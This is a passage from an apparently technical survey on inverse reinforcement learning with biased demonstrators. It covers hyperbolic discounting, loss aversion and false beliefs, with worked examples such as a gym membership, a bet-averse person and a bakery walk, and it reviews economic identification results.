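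*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 per day produces this pattern. Tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 today, while the $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and the $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23. On the thirtieth day, the person changes her mind and takes the $100.

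Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals, a result due to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955. Suppose a person can have a reward of x now or a reward of 1 a step later. She takes x if it is greater than d(1). Viewed from n steps earlier, the same rewards are worth d(n)x and d(n+1), so she prefers x if it is greater than d(n+1)/d(n). If this ratio differs from d(1), some values of x lie between the two, and for those she plans to take one reward but then takes the other. She is therefore consistent only if the ratio equals d(1) for every n, which means that d(t) = γᵗ with γ = d(1). In the hyperbolic example, the ratio rises from 1/2 to 31/32 over thirty days.

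The evidence that people discount hyperbolically comes largely from experiments with dated payments. Harrison and Lau, in *Is the evidence for hyperbolic discounting in humans just an experimental artefact?*, argue that these experiments do not control for whether participants believe they will be paid later. Suppose a participant does not discount at all but thinks there is a 15% chance that the experimenter will never send promised money. If she is offered $100 in cash now or $110 tomorrow, the $110 is worth only $93.50 to her, so she takes the cash. When both payments are in the distant future, both are promises, so she prefers the $110. Her doubt about the experimenter leads her to make the same choices as a present-biased person.

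### Three people at the gym

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates inconsistency with a gym membership. The demonstrator, here called Tomas, can go home, for a reward of 0, or buy a membership, for a reward of −1. If he buys it, he can then go home or exercise. Exercising gives him a reward of −16 immediately and 30 one step later. He discounts hyperbolically, with d(t) = 1/(1 + t).

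| Plan | Value before paying | Value after paying |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without paying | 0 | not available |
| Pay, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Pay, exercise and benefit | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

Before he pays, exercising is his best plan. Afterwards the effort is immediate and counts in full, and he would rather go home.

His behavior depends on how he handles this change. If he is *naive*, he doesn't expect it. He buys the membership because he believes he will exercise, but then goes home, which is the worst result in the middle column. If he is *sophisticated*, he predicts that he would go home after paying, so he doesn't pay. If he is *resolute*, he sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, and exercises. Skalse and Abate prove that the three types behave identically if discounting is exponential.

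They also point out that "the best policy" no longer has a clear meaning here. Tomas wants to exercise when he is at the door, but wants to go home once he has a membership in his hand. To call either preference a mistake, a learner needs a normative assumption about which one to favor. Researchers often favor the preference he has when planning ahead, since temptation isn't affecting him yet, but his choices don't show that this preference is the right one.

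### What an exponential learner concludes

Suppose a learner assumes that Tomas discounts exponentially and that going home is always worth 0. It observes naive Tomas pay and go home, day after day. Under its model, he knew when he paid that he would not exercise, so the learner has to conclude that he likes paying. No value of γ can explain his behavior with his real rewards, because an exponential discounter who was going to go home anyway would save the fee.

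Skalse and Abate add noise by putting each type's values into the Boltzmann formula. With β = 1, naive Tomas buys the membership on 73% of his visits, because buying looks better than going home by 1. Once he has paid, he exercises 27% of the time, because exercising then looks worse by 1. An exponential learner infers from the 27% that going home is the better choice after paying. Going home is worth 0, so the learner concludes that paying must itself be worth 1 to explain the 73%. Paying is actually worth −1, and the learner makes the same error whatever γ it assumes.

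Sophisticated Tomas misleads the learner in a different way. Without noise he never buys, so the record doesn't show what he would do inside the gym, and someone with no interest in fitness would leave the same one. Noise helps a little because he sometimes buys by accident, and the learner correctly infers that the fee costs him 1. The learner also finds that exercising looks 1 worse than going home, which fits a man who mildly dislikes exercise and gains nothing from it. If the learner knows that the effort of exercising has a utility of −16 and assumes that γ is 0.95, it estimates the later benefit at 15.8, about half its real size.

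The error matters to anyone who wants to help, because before he pays, sophisticated Tomas would give up to 1 for a contract that forced him to exercise, while a man with no interest in fitness would give nothing.

Resolute Tomas does not pose this problem, because an exponential discounter with the same rewards and a γ of 0.6 or more would also buy the membership and exercise.

### What remains open when the learner knows the bias

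The obvious remedy is to give the learner the correct discount function and tell it which type Tomas is. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly how much this leaves undetermined. For a naive person, the Boltzmann formula uses

Q_N(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + max V₁(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and V₁(s′) is the value of the rewards from s′ onward with weights d(1), d(2) and so on. The maximum is over all policies, because a naive person assumes that he will follow whichever one looks best now. For a sophisticated person, Q_S replaces the maximum with the value of the policy that he will actually follow.

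Their first result is that two reward functions R₁ and R₂ produce the same naive behavior exactly when

Q_N(s,a) under R₂ = Q_N(s,a) under R₁ − Φ(s)

for some function Φ that assigns a number to each state. The same holds for sophisticated behavior with Q_S. The reason is that Boltzmann probabilities depend only on differences between the values of the available actions, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. This is the counterpart of the potential shaping that made Nadia's rewards ambiguous. Shaping for an exponential discounter has a simple formula, but here one has to build R₂ by working backward from the final states, and the result depends on the dynamics.

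Shaping was harmless in Nadia's case as long as her environment stayed the same, but here it can cause harm even then. Skalse and Abate's second result concerns a helper who uses the inferred rewards to find the best policy for an exponential discounter with factor γ. Let f be the demonstrator's planner. Suppose that d(1) ≠ γ and that his actions affect the chance of reaching at least one non-final state. Then for every R₁ there is an R₂ with f(R₁) = f(R₂) but a different best policy under γ. This is true for naive, sophisticated and resolute demonstrators. Choosing γ = d(1) does not fully solve the problem, because a hyperbolic discounter's weights differ from γᵗ at longer delays. Skalse and Abate prove that any difference within the longest possible episode makes the best policy ambiguous in at least some environments.

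The three reward functions below all fit naive Tomas. Each makes him buy on 73% of his visits and then exercise 27% of the time.

| | Real rewards | Likes paying | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | 1 | 19 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 | −56 |
| Benefit of exercise | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Going home after buying | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| Going home without buying | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best policy at γ = 0.9 | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home | Go home without buying |

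The last column follows the construction in Skalse and Abate's proof. It adds 20 to the reward for buying and subtracts 20/d(1) = 40 from the reward for whatever Tomas does next. Tomas gives the next step half weight, so the two changes cancel for him. A helper that plans with γ = 0.9 gives the 40 a weight of 36, so buying looks like a bad idea. If the helper keeps him out of the gym, it loses 8.9, measured by his real rewards at that discount factor.

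The middle column shows the same misinterpretation that the exponential learner reached. A learner with the right model of Tomas doesn't have to conclude that he likes paying, but it can't rule that out from his behavior.

The most important assumption behind these theorems is that rewards can be anything at all. The shaped rewards give Tomas −40 for going home with a membership and 0 for going home without one. Suppose the learner knows that going home is worth 0 either way and that the fee costs him 1. Let e be the reward of exercising and j the later benefit. His behavior after paying gives e + j/2 = −1, and his behavior before paying gives −1 + e/2 + j/3 = 1. The only solution is e = −16 and j = 30, so the learner recovers his rewards exactly. His naivety even helps, because at the door he acts on a plan he won't carry out, which shows how he values exercise in advance.

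The same two facts do not determine e and j if Tomas is sophisticated. He knows at the door that he will go home after paying, so his decision there depends on the fee and not on exercise. The learner has only the equation e + j/2 = −1, which is consistent with both j = 30 and j = 0. Tomas would benefit from a contract that forced him to exercise in the first case but not in the second.

Skalse and Abate also assume that the learner sees only one environment, though a change in prices or in the delay before the benefit could provide further evidence. Episodes have to end because the hyperbolic weights 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity, which would otherwise leave some policies without a finite value. The second theorem also applies when an unbiased, exponential discounter with one γ provides the data and the helper plans with another. A hyperbolic discounter is a harder case because no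 exponential planner can match all of his weights.

The proofs show that a misleading reward function always exists, but not that a sensible learner would adopt it. To change the best policy by shaping in this example, the learner has to add more than 11 to the reward for buying, which implies that paying a fee is very enjoyable. A learner that initially assigned this a low probability would usually make the right choice, but it would do so because of its starting assumptions rather than Tomas's behavior.

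### Inferring the bias and the preference together

Evans and colleagues built a learner with starting assumptions of this kind. It does not require anyone to specify in advance whether a person is biased. Their demonstrators walk through a small grid of streets to eat at a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a donut store. Each restaurant gives an immediate reward on arrival and a delayed one a step later, so donuts can be pleasant at first and disappointing afterwards.

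All the walkers choose by the Boltzmann formula, and the biased ones discount hyperbolically. A naive walker assumes that when he reaches a corner he will judge the options as he does now, from a distance. A sophisticated walker knows he will judge them differently once the delay has shrunk to zero. In one example, the naive walker takes the shortest route to the cafe, comes to a donut store and goes in. The sophisticated walker takes a longer route to avoid the store.

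The learner assigns a probability to each of many combinations of five things: the rewards, the walker's beliefs about which places are open, his type (unbiased, naive or sophisticated), the steepness k of his discounting, and the amount of noise. At first, the five are independent, and all values within a fixed range are equally likely. The learner then multiplies the probability of each combination by the probability that such a walker would take the observed route. Evans and colleagues computed this exactly, on a grid of possible values.

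The learner can learn a lot from a single walk. The naive walker ended up at the more distant of two identical donut stores. If he had only wanted a donut, he would have gone to the nearer one, so the learner infers that he is either very noisy or naive. If he is naive, he must value the cafe more than a donut, because he set off toward it, but not by enough to resist the donut store when he got close to it.

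When the learner observes several walks, it can infer that the walker prefers the place he chose less often. In one case, a walker chose donuts twice and the cafe once, taking the long way round on his trip to the cafe. The learner assigned a 59% probability to his preferring the cafe. This probability rose when the researchers assigned a lower prior probability to high noise. A model without time inconsistency inferred that he preferred donuts and could explain the cafe trip only as a random error.

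Nobody had walked these routes, so there were no true preferences to compare the answers with. Evans and colleagues instead compared the answers with the judgments of people who saw the same maps.

- In the first experiment, 120 people rated four explanations of the naive or the sophisticated route on a scale from 1 to 3. They knew that the walker was well informed, and they had already seen him go to the cafe twice. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
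- In the second, 31 people explained the naive route in their own words and 40 explained the sophisticated one, without knowing the walker's past choices or what he knew. The learner and the participants agreed on the three leading kinds of explanation in each case. Both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above time inconsistency, which fits these routes only for a narrow range of rewards.
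- In the third, 50 people saw the three walks with two donut trips, and 54% of them thought that the walker preferred the cafe.

The first experiment is good evidence that people think of temptation when they explain behavior, but the third is weak evidence for anything more. Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of error of 7 points. For 50 independent answers, the standard error is already about 7 points, so the 95% margin is about 14. The result is therefore compatible with people guessing. It does suggest that people don't just count choices, since a count would have favored donuts.

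Agreement with human judges also can't show that a learner is right about what someone wants. If Armstrong is correct that people understand each other through shared assumptions, the experiments test whether the learner shares its judges' assumptions. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgment. Their learner also avoids much of the ambiguity in Skalse and Abate's theorems because it attaches rewards to restaurants. This excludes the possibility that a walker took the long way because he likes walking, although some people would give that explanation.

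### Measuring present bias in real choices

Economists ran into the same ambiguity decades ago when they tried to estimate discounting from decisions with real consequences. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, proved that choices alone cannot determine even an ordinary exponential discount factor. Given suitable rewards, a model in which people care only about the present can explain anything they do. For example, someone may go for medical screening because she cares about her future health or because she enjoys the visit.

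Their solution was an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some observable fact affects what will happen later but not how rewarding an action is now. Suppose two groups of women are deciding whether to have a screening test. The test has the same immediate reward u for everyone, but its later benefit is 4 for the first group and 2 for the second. If the women give the future a weight of D, and β is 1, the logarithm of the odds of taking the test is u + 4D in the first group and u + 2D in the second. If 73% of the first group and 50% of the second take it, these logarithms are 1 and 0, so D is 0.5 and u is −1.

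Without the restriction, each group could have its own u. The choices would then fit women who ignore the future entirely, if the first group enjoyed the test and the second didn't mind it. With the restriction, the difference between the groups can only come from concern for the future. In real applications the researcher isn't given the later benefits, but Magnac and Thesmar show how to compute the relevant values from people's choices in the next period. They also assume the researcher knows the distribution of the noise.

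Present bias adds at least one unknown. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter gives weights of bδ and bδ² to rewards one and two steps away. If one comparison of groups puts the first weight at 0.5 and another puts the second at 0.45, then δ is 0.9 and b is about 0.56. Naivety is harder to measure because it concerns what a person expects her future self to do, and no record of behavior contains that expectation.

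Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, tried to estimate all three from women's decisions about mammograms. Nearly a quarter of the women did not have the test as advised. One of the excluded facts was whether a woman's mother was still alive or had died after the age of 70, which they assumed affects a woman's health prospects but not how unpleasant she finds the test. They estimated b at about 0.72 and the b that women expected of their future selves at about 0.99. These estimates imply that the women were present-biased and almost completely unaware of it.

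The assumption about mothers is open to doubt, since a woman who lost her mother early may dread the test more. There is also a mathematical problem. The version of the paper published in 2015 contains a proposition that data of this kind almost always determine all the parameters. *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) showed that the proposition is empty, because its proof excludes a negligible set of possible data that contains every data set the model can generate. The proof also relies on having more equations than unknowns, which is not enough. For instance, three measurements that each equal a + b give three equations but don't determine a and b separately.

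Fang and Wang's estimates may still be right, but their proof does not exclude other values that fit equally well. Abbring and Daljord add that even for an exponential discounter, one exclusion restriction generally narrows the discount factor to a finite list of candidates, and to a single value only in special cases. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) find in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that for sophisticated present-biased people, exclusion restrictions usually identify the discount factors, but estimating them precisely is hard.

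In *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025) collected data to deal with these problems. They studied households in rural Odisha, a part of India where malaria is common, that could buy insecticide-treated bed nets on credit. Nearly half bought none, although people in the area expected malaria to be costly and believed the nets worked. The nets also need regular re-treatment with insecticide, which gives present-biased owners a second opportunity to delay.

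The study uses two exclusion restrictions. First, Mahajan and colleagues assume that households' stated beliefs about how their circumstances would develop affect decisions only through the expected future. The second restriction concerns answers to survey questions about time preferences, which imperfectly indicate whether a household is consistent, naive or sophisticated. The researchers assume that these answers give no further information about a household's choices once its type is known. This lets them estimate how common each type is without classifying any single household.

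Mahajan and colleagues estimate that about a third of households are time-consistent, half are naive and a sixth are sophisticated. Their estimates of b are very low, at 0.06 for naive households and 0.16 for sophisticated ones. They calculate that present bias raised the typical household's expected malaria costs by about four times the price of a net. A naive household, with b at 0.06, would weigh a future cost of that size as if it were about a quarter of the net's price, which helps explain why it would not buy one.

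Inferring a person's type from a single choice can be misleading. Some households in Odisha could buy a contract that included two prepaid re-treatments of their nets. Naive households bought it more often than sophisticated ones, perhaps because they fully expected to re-treat their nets anyway and saw no reason not to pay in advance. The reverse would have been expected, because the contract protects sophisticated households from their own later reluctance, and economists commonly assume that people who buy such contracts are aware of their bias.

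The estimates of b call for more caution than the finding that the bias exists. Mahajan and colleagues prove that their general model determines the discounting of consistent and sophisticated households, but without further assumptions it gives only upper and lower limits for naive ones. They also assume that unobserved influences on a household's decisions are independent from one period to the next. A family that was short of money for the whole study would violate this assumption and might look more present-biased than it is. The researchers found that the estimated bias becomes stronger if the model ignores differences in immediate rewards between the types of household, so part of what looks like impatience can be a difference in what people want.

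Estimates also vary widely between settings. Fang and Wang cite a study of work and welfare decisions by never-married mothers in the United States that estimated b at 0.34, between their own 0.72 and the figures from Odisha. The studies differ in their populations, period lengths and assumptions about rewards. A learner that applied one study's estimate of b to another group could therefore be badly wrong about what those people want.

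## A demonstrator who weighs losses more than gains

Losing $100 bothers most people more than gaining $100 pleases them. Psychologists call this loss aversion, and economists have a standard formula for it. A learner that uses the formula and sees the right choices can measure how loss-averse a person is. But it can't tell from those choices whether the person's loss aversion is a mistake, and a helper would treat the person differently if it were.

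### Prospect theory

Expected utility theory, the usual model of choice under risk, assigns a utility to each level of wealth a person might end up with and averages these utilities by their probabilities. In prospect theory, people instead judge outcomes as gains or losses from a *reference point*, which is usually what they have now. The standard version comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. A common formula for the value of gaining or losing an amount x is

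v(x) = xᵃ for a gain, and v(x) = −λxᵃ for a loss.

λ measures loss aversion. At λ = 2, a loss counts for twice as much as a gain of the same size. If a is below 1, each further dollar matters less the further it is from the reference point, which makes people cautious about large gains and willing to gamble to avoid a large loss. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 2.25 for λ and 0.88 for a.

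People also treat probabilities unevenly. Going from a 99% chance to certainty affects their choices more than going from 10% to 11%. Prospect theory therefore replaces each probability p with a weight:

w(p) = pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)^(1/c).

Tversky and Kahneman estimated c at 0.61 for gains, so a 5% chance of winning counts as about 13% and a 95% chance as about 79%. This helps explain why a person may both buy lottery tickets and prefer a sure gain to a very likely larger one. If a gamble has several possible gains, the weight of each one is w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing better). Losses are weighted the same way, using the chance of doing at least that badly and the chance of doing worse.

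### One bet and three bets

Suppose Ruth can take an even bet to win $150 or lose $100, which would earn her $25 on average. We set a to 1 and leave the probabilities alone, so that loss aversion is her only departure from the usual model. With λ = 2.25, the bet is worth

0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −37.5,

and she refuses it. Now suppose she can take three such bets as a bundle, and judges them by their total.

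| Bets won | Probability | Total | Value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 450 | 450 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 3/8 | −50 | −112.5 |
| 0 | 1/8 | −300 | −675 |

The average of the last column is about +4.7, so she accepts. Wins cancel some of the losses before she weighs them. Not every loss-averse person would switch like this. If we add Tversky and Kahneman's other estimates, the bundle is worth about −17, and Ruth would refuse both offers.

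A learner that ignores the reference point gets strange results from these choices. Suppose it assumes that Ruth's reward is proportional to money and that she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with β = 0.04. She takes the single bet 18% of the time. Since the bet pays $25 on average, the learner infers that a dollar is worth −1.5 to her, which would mean she prefers to be poorer. She takes the bundle 55% of the time, so from those choices the learner infers that a dollar is worth +0.06. If it sees equal numbers of both choices, its best estimate is −0.07, meaning that Ruth hardly cares about money but slightly prefers to have less of it.

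A more flexible learner could model the demonstrator's utility as a curved function of wealth, with an extra dollar worth less to her the more she has. This would explain why she refuses the single bet, but not why she accepts the bundle. If she would refuse a single bet even after winning or losing a few hundred dollars, then she would want to skip the third bet however the first two turned out, so two bets are better for her than three. By the same reasoning, one is better than two and none is better than one, an argument Paul Samuelson published in 1963. The learner therefore has to treat one of her choices as a mistake.

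A learner with the right model can explain both choices. Ruth refuses the single bet only if λ is above 1.5 and accepts the bundle only if λ is below 2.33, so the two choices give a fairly narrow range. More bets with different stakes would narrow it further. However, the right model only corrects for the harm the bias does to inference. Tomas's naivety about the gym revealed something about his rewards, but in simulations prospect bias alone never improved inference.

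### Telling loss aversion from other kinds of caution

Ruth's refusal of the single bet could also be due to curved utility, the traditional explanation. Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved a "calibration theorem" that makes this explanation implausible. If people turned down small bets because of curved utility of wealth, they would also have to turn down absurdly good large ones.

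Ruth's bet gives a simple version of the proof. Suppose she would refuse it at her present wealth and at any higher wealth, and let losing $100 cost her 1 unit of utility. Because she refuses, gaining $150 is worth at most 1. If she already had that $150 she would refuse again, so the next $150 is worth no more than the last $100 she gained, which is at most 2/3. The $150 after that is worth at most 4/9, and so on. Any prize, however large, is therefore worth at most

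1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3.

Losing $300 lowers her utility by at least 3, because money is worth more to her the less she has. She would have to refuse an even bet to lose $300 or win a billion. In Rabin's own example, a person who refuses an even bet to win $11 or lose $10 would also have to refuse any even bet in which she might lose $100.

Another possible explanation is that Ruth thinks in terms of final wealth but gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In *Resolving Rabin's Paradox*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017) note that this could explain Rabin's example if people treated an even chance of winning as less than 47.6%. They add that measured weights are typically below that. Ruth would have to treat it as less than 40%, slightly below Tversky and Kahneman's 42%. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* extends arguments like Rabin's to many such alternatives.

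A learner would have to see several choices to tell these explanations apart. In the table below, the cautious person with curved utility would refuse the first bet at any wealth. The person who overweights bad outcomes ignores the best fifth of the possibilities and averages the rest.

| Choice | Curved utility | Extra weight on bad outcomes | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or an even chance of +150 or −100 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
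| Nothing, or three such bets as a bundle | Nothing | The bets | The bets |
| Nothing, or an even chance of +1,000,000 or −300 | Nothing | The bet | The bet |
| 200 for sure, or an even chance of 350 or 100 | 200 for sure | 200 for sure | The gamble |

The bundle and the million-dollar bet rule out curved utility, but only the last row, which is the first bet with $200 added to every outcome, separates loss aversion from the extra weight. Someone who thinks about final wealth would treat it as she would the first bet if she were $200 richer. Ruth sees no losses in it, so she gambles.

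Bleichrodt and colleagues based their experiment on this contrast. They compare people who face a bet from a higher starting point with people who see the extra money as part of the outcomes. A researcher can't easily make one person much richer to see whether she still refuses, so the experiment relies on other people's choices. If most people who are €11 richer than she is refuse the bet, she would probably refuse it too if she had €11 more. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that reference points explain refusals like those in Rabin's example, and that curved utility and probability weighting play no role.

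The test in the last row depends on Ruth's reference point. If she already thinks of the $200 as hers, the gamble becomes a chance to gain $150 or lose $100, and she turns it down. Her four answers then match the third column, and the learner infers that she isn't loss-averse. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that no formal theory of framing was available, so a learner has to assume a reference point or find other evidence of it.

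Researchers also disagree about how large λ usually is. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Brown and colleagues put the average at about 1.96, but a later reanalysis is titled *Loss aversion is not robust*. In 2015, Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart found that they could eliminate or even reverse loss aversion by changing the range of gains and losses they offered. The λ that a learner estimates from one set of bets may therefore not apply to another.

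### Cautious drivers and cup stackers

IRL researchers began studying caution with a different model. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, assumed that a person considers a whole set of probability distributions, called a risk envelope, and judges each action by its average cost under the worst one:

ρ(Z) = max E_q[Z], where Z is the cost and the maximum is over all distributions q in the set.

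Suppose the car ahead brakes 30% of the time, and the driver behind it loses 10 when it does. If her set of probabilities contains only the true one, her expected loss is 3 and she is risk-neutral. If the set includes probabilities of up to 85%, her worst-case expected loss is 8.5 and she keeps a longer distance. The model also covers people who dislike not knowing the odds. In a well-known experiment, people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than one with an unknown mixture, whichever color wins.

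Ten people used a joystick to follow an erratic simulated car as closely as they could without passing it. Every two seconds, the car's next movement was drawn at random from five options. Majumdar and colleagues divided each two-second period to separate what the drivers wanted from how they handled risk. Just after each draw, the driver briefly faced no uncertainty, so the researchers inferred her costs from how she reacted, then used these costs to infer her risk envelope from how she had prepared for the draw. This works if her costs are the same before and after the draw and she chooses well when nothing is uncertain.

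With a minute of training data per driver, the model predicted following distance for eight of the ten drivers better than risk-neutral IRL did, by about 30% in the best case. For one of the other two, its error was twice as large, because the inferred envelope included almost every possible distribution.

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), Singh, Lacotte and colleagues repeated the study with ten people in a more realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. This time they estimated the costs and the risk envelope together, choosing the combination that made the observed driving most probable. Predictions of following distance improved for all ten drivers, by 3% to 22%. The most cautious driver stayed about six car lengths back and behaved as though the car ahead would brake 50 to 85% of the time, when the true figure was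 30%. Both methods inferred similar costs for this driver, so the better predictions came mainly from the risk envelope.

These studies measured how well the model predicted behavior, and nobody knows what the drivers' true costs were. The researchers never told participants the probabilities, so the cautious driver may have believed that the other car braked more often than it did. The model also can't represent Ruth's kind of loss aversion. Adding a fixed amount to every outcome never changes which action it ranks highest, so it always predicts the sure $200 in the last row of the table.

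*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) draws on behavioral economics and tests its method on a model of ride-sharing passengers built from real prices and travel times. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) uses prospect theory as a robot's model of humans, with the theory's value and probability formulas inside the Boltzmann rule.

In the first study, 30 people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would make them late, which carried a smaller fine. Most chose to stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and driving on was better on average. In this low-risk case, the prospect-theory model fitted their choices much better than the Boltzmann model. The two models fitted about equally well when the chance was 95% and stopping was the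 better choice. When one option was clearly better, people chose it 93% of the time.

In the second study, people built a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Most of the 50 people who took part online chose the stable tower, and the ten who worked with the actual robot chose it in 75% of trials. The Boltzmann model predicted that they would build the unstable tower, so the robot kept reaching for the cups they wanted. With the prospect-theory model, the robot got in their way less and they finished sooner.

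The result is useful for robot design but is weaker evidence about loss aversion. A Boltzmann model can never give the worse of two options more than a 50% chance, so almost any model with extra parameters would have fitted better. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameter estimates, prospect theory predicts the unstable tower, which it values at 15.7 against 14.0 for the stable one. Kwon and colleagues instead fitted the parameters to their own participants. Nobody could lose points in this task, so loss aversion explains the choice only if people already thought of the 20 points as theirs. The robot also had to know the rewards and probabilities in advance, and a value learner doesn't know them.

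*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this line of work from average returns to their whole distribution. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) instead derives behavior like that in prospect theory from optimal planning in environments where some states are catastrophic, which implies that the cautious person may not be making a mistake.

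### Is loss aversion an error?

Suppose a learner has found that λ = 2.25 and predicts all of Ruth's bets correctly. Losing $100 might have a reward of −100 for her, which her planner exaggerates, or a reward of −225, which her planner weighs correctly. Both accounts predict the same choices in every bet, so her case is a realistic example of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved. The learner needs a normative assumption to choose between them.

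The researchers who studied drivers and cup stackers made different assumptions about cautious choices. Kwon et al. call these choices "suboptimal" and attribute them to a cognitive bias. Majumdar et al. and Singh et al. write about risk preferences, and they want robots to be able to imitate a cautious driver's style. Their model rests on axioms that its inventors proposed to make judgments of risk rational.

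One reason to call loss aversion an error is that it makes people's choices depend on how the options are described. Ruth gambles if the $200 is part of the offer and refuses if she received it last week, although she would end up with the same money. Loss aversion also costs her money. If she took a hundred of these bets, she would gain $2,500 on average and end up poorer less than 2% of the time, but if she refuses them one by one, she gets nothing. People may also be wrong about how losses will feel. In experiments by Deborah Kermer and colleagues in 2006, participants expected losing to hurt more than it did.

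But Ruth's distress at losing may be real. If she lies awake after losing $100 and barely notices winning $150, a helper who takes the bet for her makes her life worse. Present-biased people disagree with their own earlier plans, which gives a learner some reason to think they have made a mistake. Ruth may show no such disagreement if she refuses the bet today, plans to refuse it next month, and is glad afterwards that she did.

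The learner may also have left out some consequences. Suppose Ruth is not loss-averse, but her bank charges $125 whenever her balance falls below its present level. A loss of $100 then costs her $225, so she refuses the single bet, and she makes the same choice as a loss-averse person in every other row of the table. To tell the difference, the learner could look at her bank's terms or wait until she has more money. If she had an extra $200 in her account and was used to having it, a loss-averse Ruth would still refuse the bet, but a Ruth who was only avoiding the fee would accept it.

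Now suppose an assistant can place bets for Ruth, the bank charges no fee, and Ruth reacts to results when she hears them. The fitted model is the same in both columns below.

| What the assistant does | Value if loss aversion is an error | Value if it is what she cares about |
|---|---|---|
| Places no bets | 0 | 0 |
| Places one bet | +25 | −37.5 |
| Places three and reports each result | +75 | −112.5 |
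| Places three and reports only the total | +75 | +4.7 |

If Ruth's loss aversion is an error, the assistant should place as many bets as it can, however it reports them. If her loss aversion reflects what she cares about, the assistant should refuse single bets, and a bundle of bets can help or hurt her depending on how the assistant reports it. An assistant that doesn't know which is true can still place three bets and report the total, provided Ruth agrees to hear only the total.

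Losses may also feel worse to Ruth than equal gains feel good, but by less than she expects. A single bet is good for her if the λ that describes her actual experience is below 1.5, and bad for her if it is above. Her choices can't show which is the case, because they reveal only the λ she acts on, which is 2.25.

Economists face the same problem when they evaluate policies. In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, Reck and Seibold (2026) study German workers who treat the normal retirement age as a reference point when they decide when to stop working. They find that raising this age slightly would improve welfare, but that paying people to retire later has an ambiguous effect. In an earlier version of the paper, they explain that the effects of price changes depend strongly on whether one considers reference dependence a bias or a genuine preference.

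## A demonstrator with false beliefs

A person can also choose badly because she is wrong about the facts. She may walk to a shop that has closed, or start an essay too late because she thinks it will take one evening. Most people would agree that these are mistakes, so a helper needs a weaker normative assumption here than it does for Ruth. The harder problem is finding out what she believes. Her actions depend on both her beliefs and her desires, and a learner can often explain her actions while getting both wrong.

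### A walk to the bakery

Hana sometimes walks to a bakery that may be closed. The walk itself has a value of −4 to her. Suppose she believes the bakery is open with probability 0.5 and values its bread at 10. Setting out is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1. If she were certain that it was open but valued the bread at 5, setting out would be worth 1 × 5 − 4, which is also 1. With β = 1, she goes on 73% of days in either case. Only the product of probability and value affects her choice, so a learner could not separate the two however many of her choices it observed.

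An assistant may need to tell them apart. Suppose the assistant can have the bread delivered at a cost of 7 and finds out that the bakery is open. It should order the bread if she values it at 10, but not if she values it at 5.

A bet might help show how likely Hana thinks it is that the bakery is open. If she will pay up to $5 for a ticket that pays $10 when it is open, she probably thinks the chance is 50%. This assumes that a dollar is worth as much to her when the bakery is open as when it is closed, which is reasonable for a bakery but not for everything people bet on.

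### Savage's framework and its critics

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a general theory of how choices reveal beliefs. In his framework, a state is a complete description of the relevant facts, and an act gives a consequence in each state. He proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, she ranks every act f by

Σ p(s)u(f(s)),

where p(s) is her probability for state s and u is her utility function. Only one p fits her choices, and only one u apart from its scale and zero point. Choices therefore seem to reveal beliefs and desires separately.

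They do so only if a consequence has the same utility in every state. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, gives the standard proof. Take any other probabilities q that are positive in every state, and let the utility of a consequence x depend on the state:

v(s,x) = u(x) × p(s)/q(s).

Then q(s)v(s,x) = p(s)u(x), so every act keeps its expected utility and the person makes the same choices. One could even assign the same beliefs to everyone who satisfies the axioms and explain all the differences in their choices by how much they care about what happens in each state. Someone who never prepares for a flood may think floods are impossible, or she may not care what she owns if one comes.

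Baccelli adds that a learner can recover desires better than beliefs. In every state that the person considers possible, v ranks the consequences in the same order as u. A learner can find out that Hana prefers $20 to $10 whether or not the bakery is open, but not whether money matters more to her in one case than in the other.

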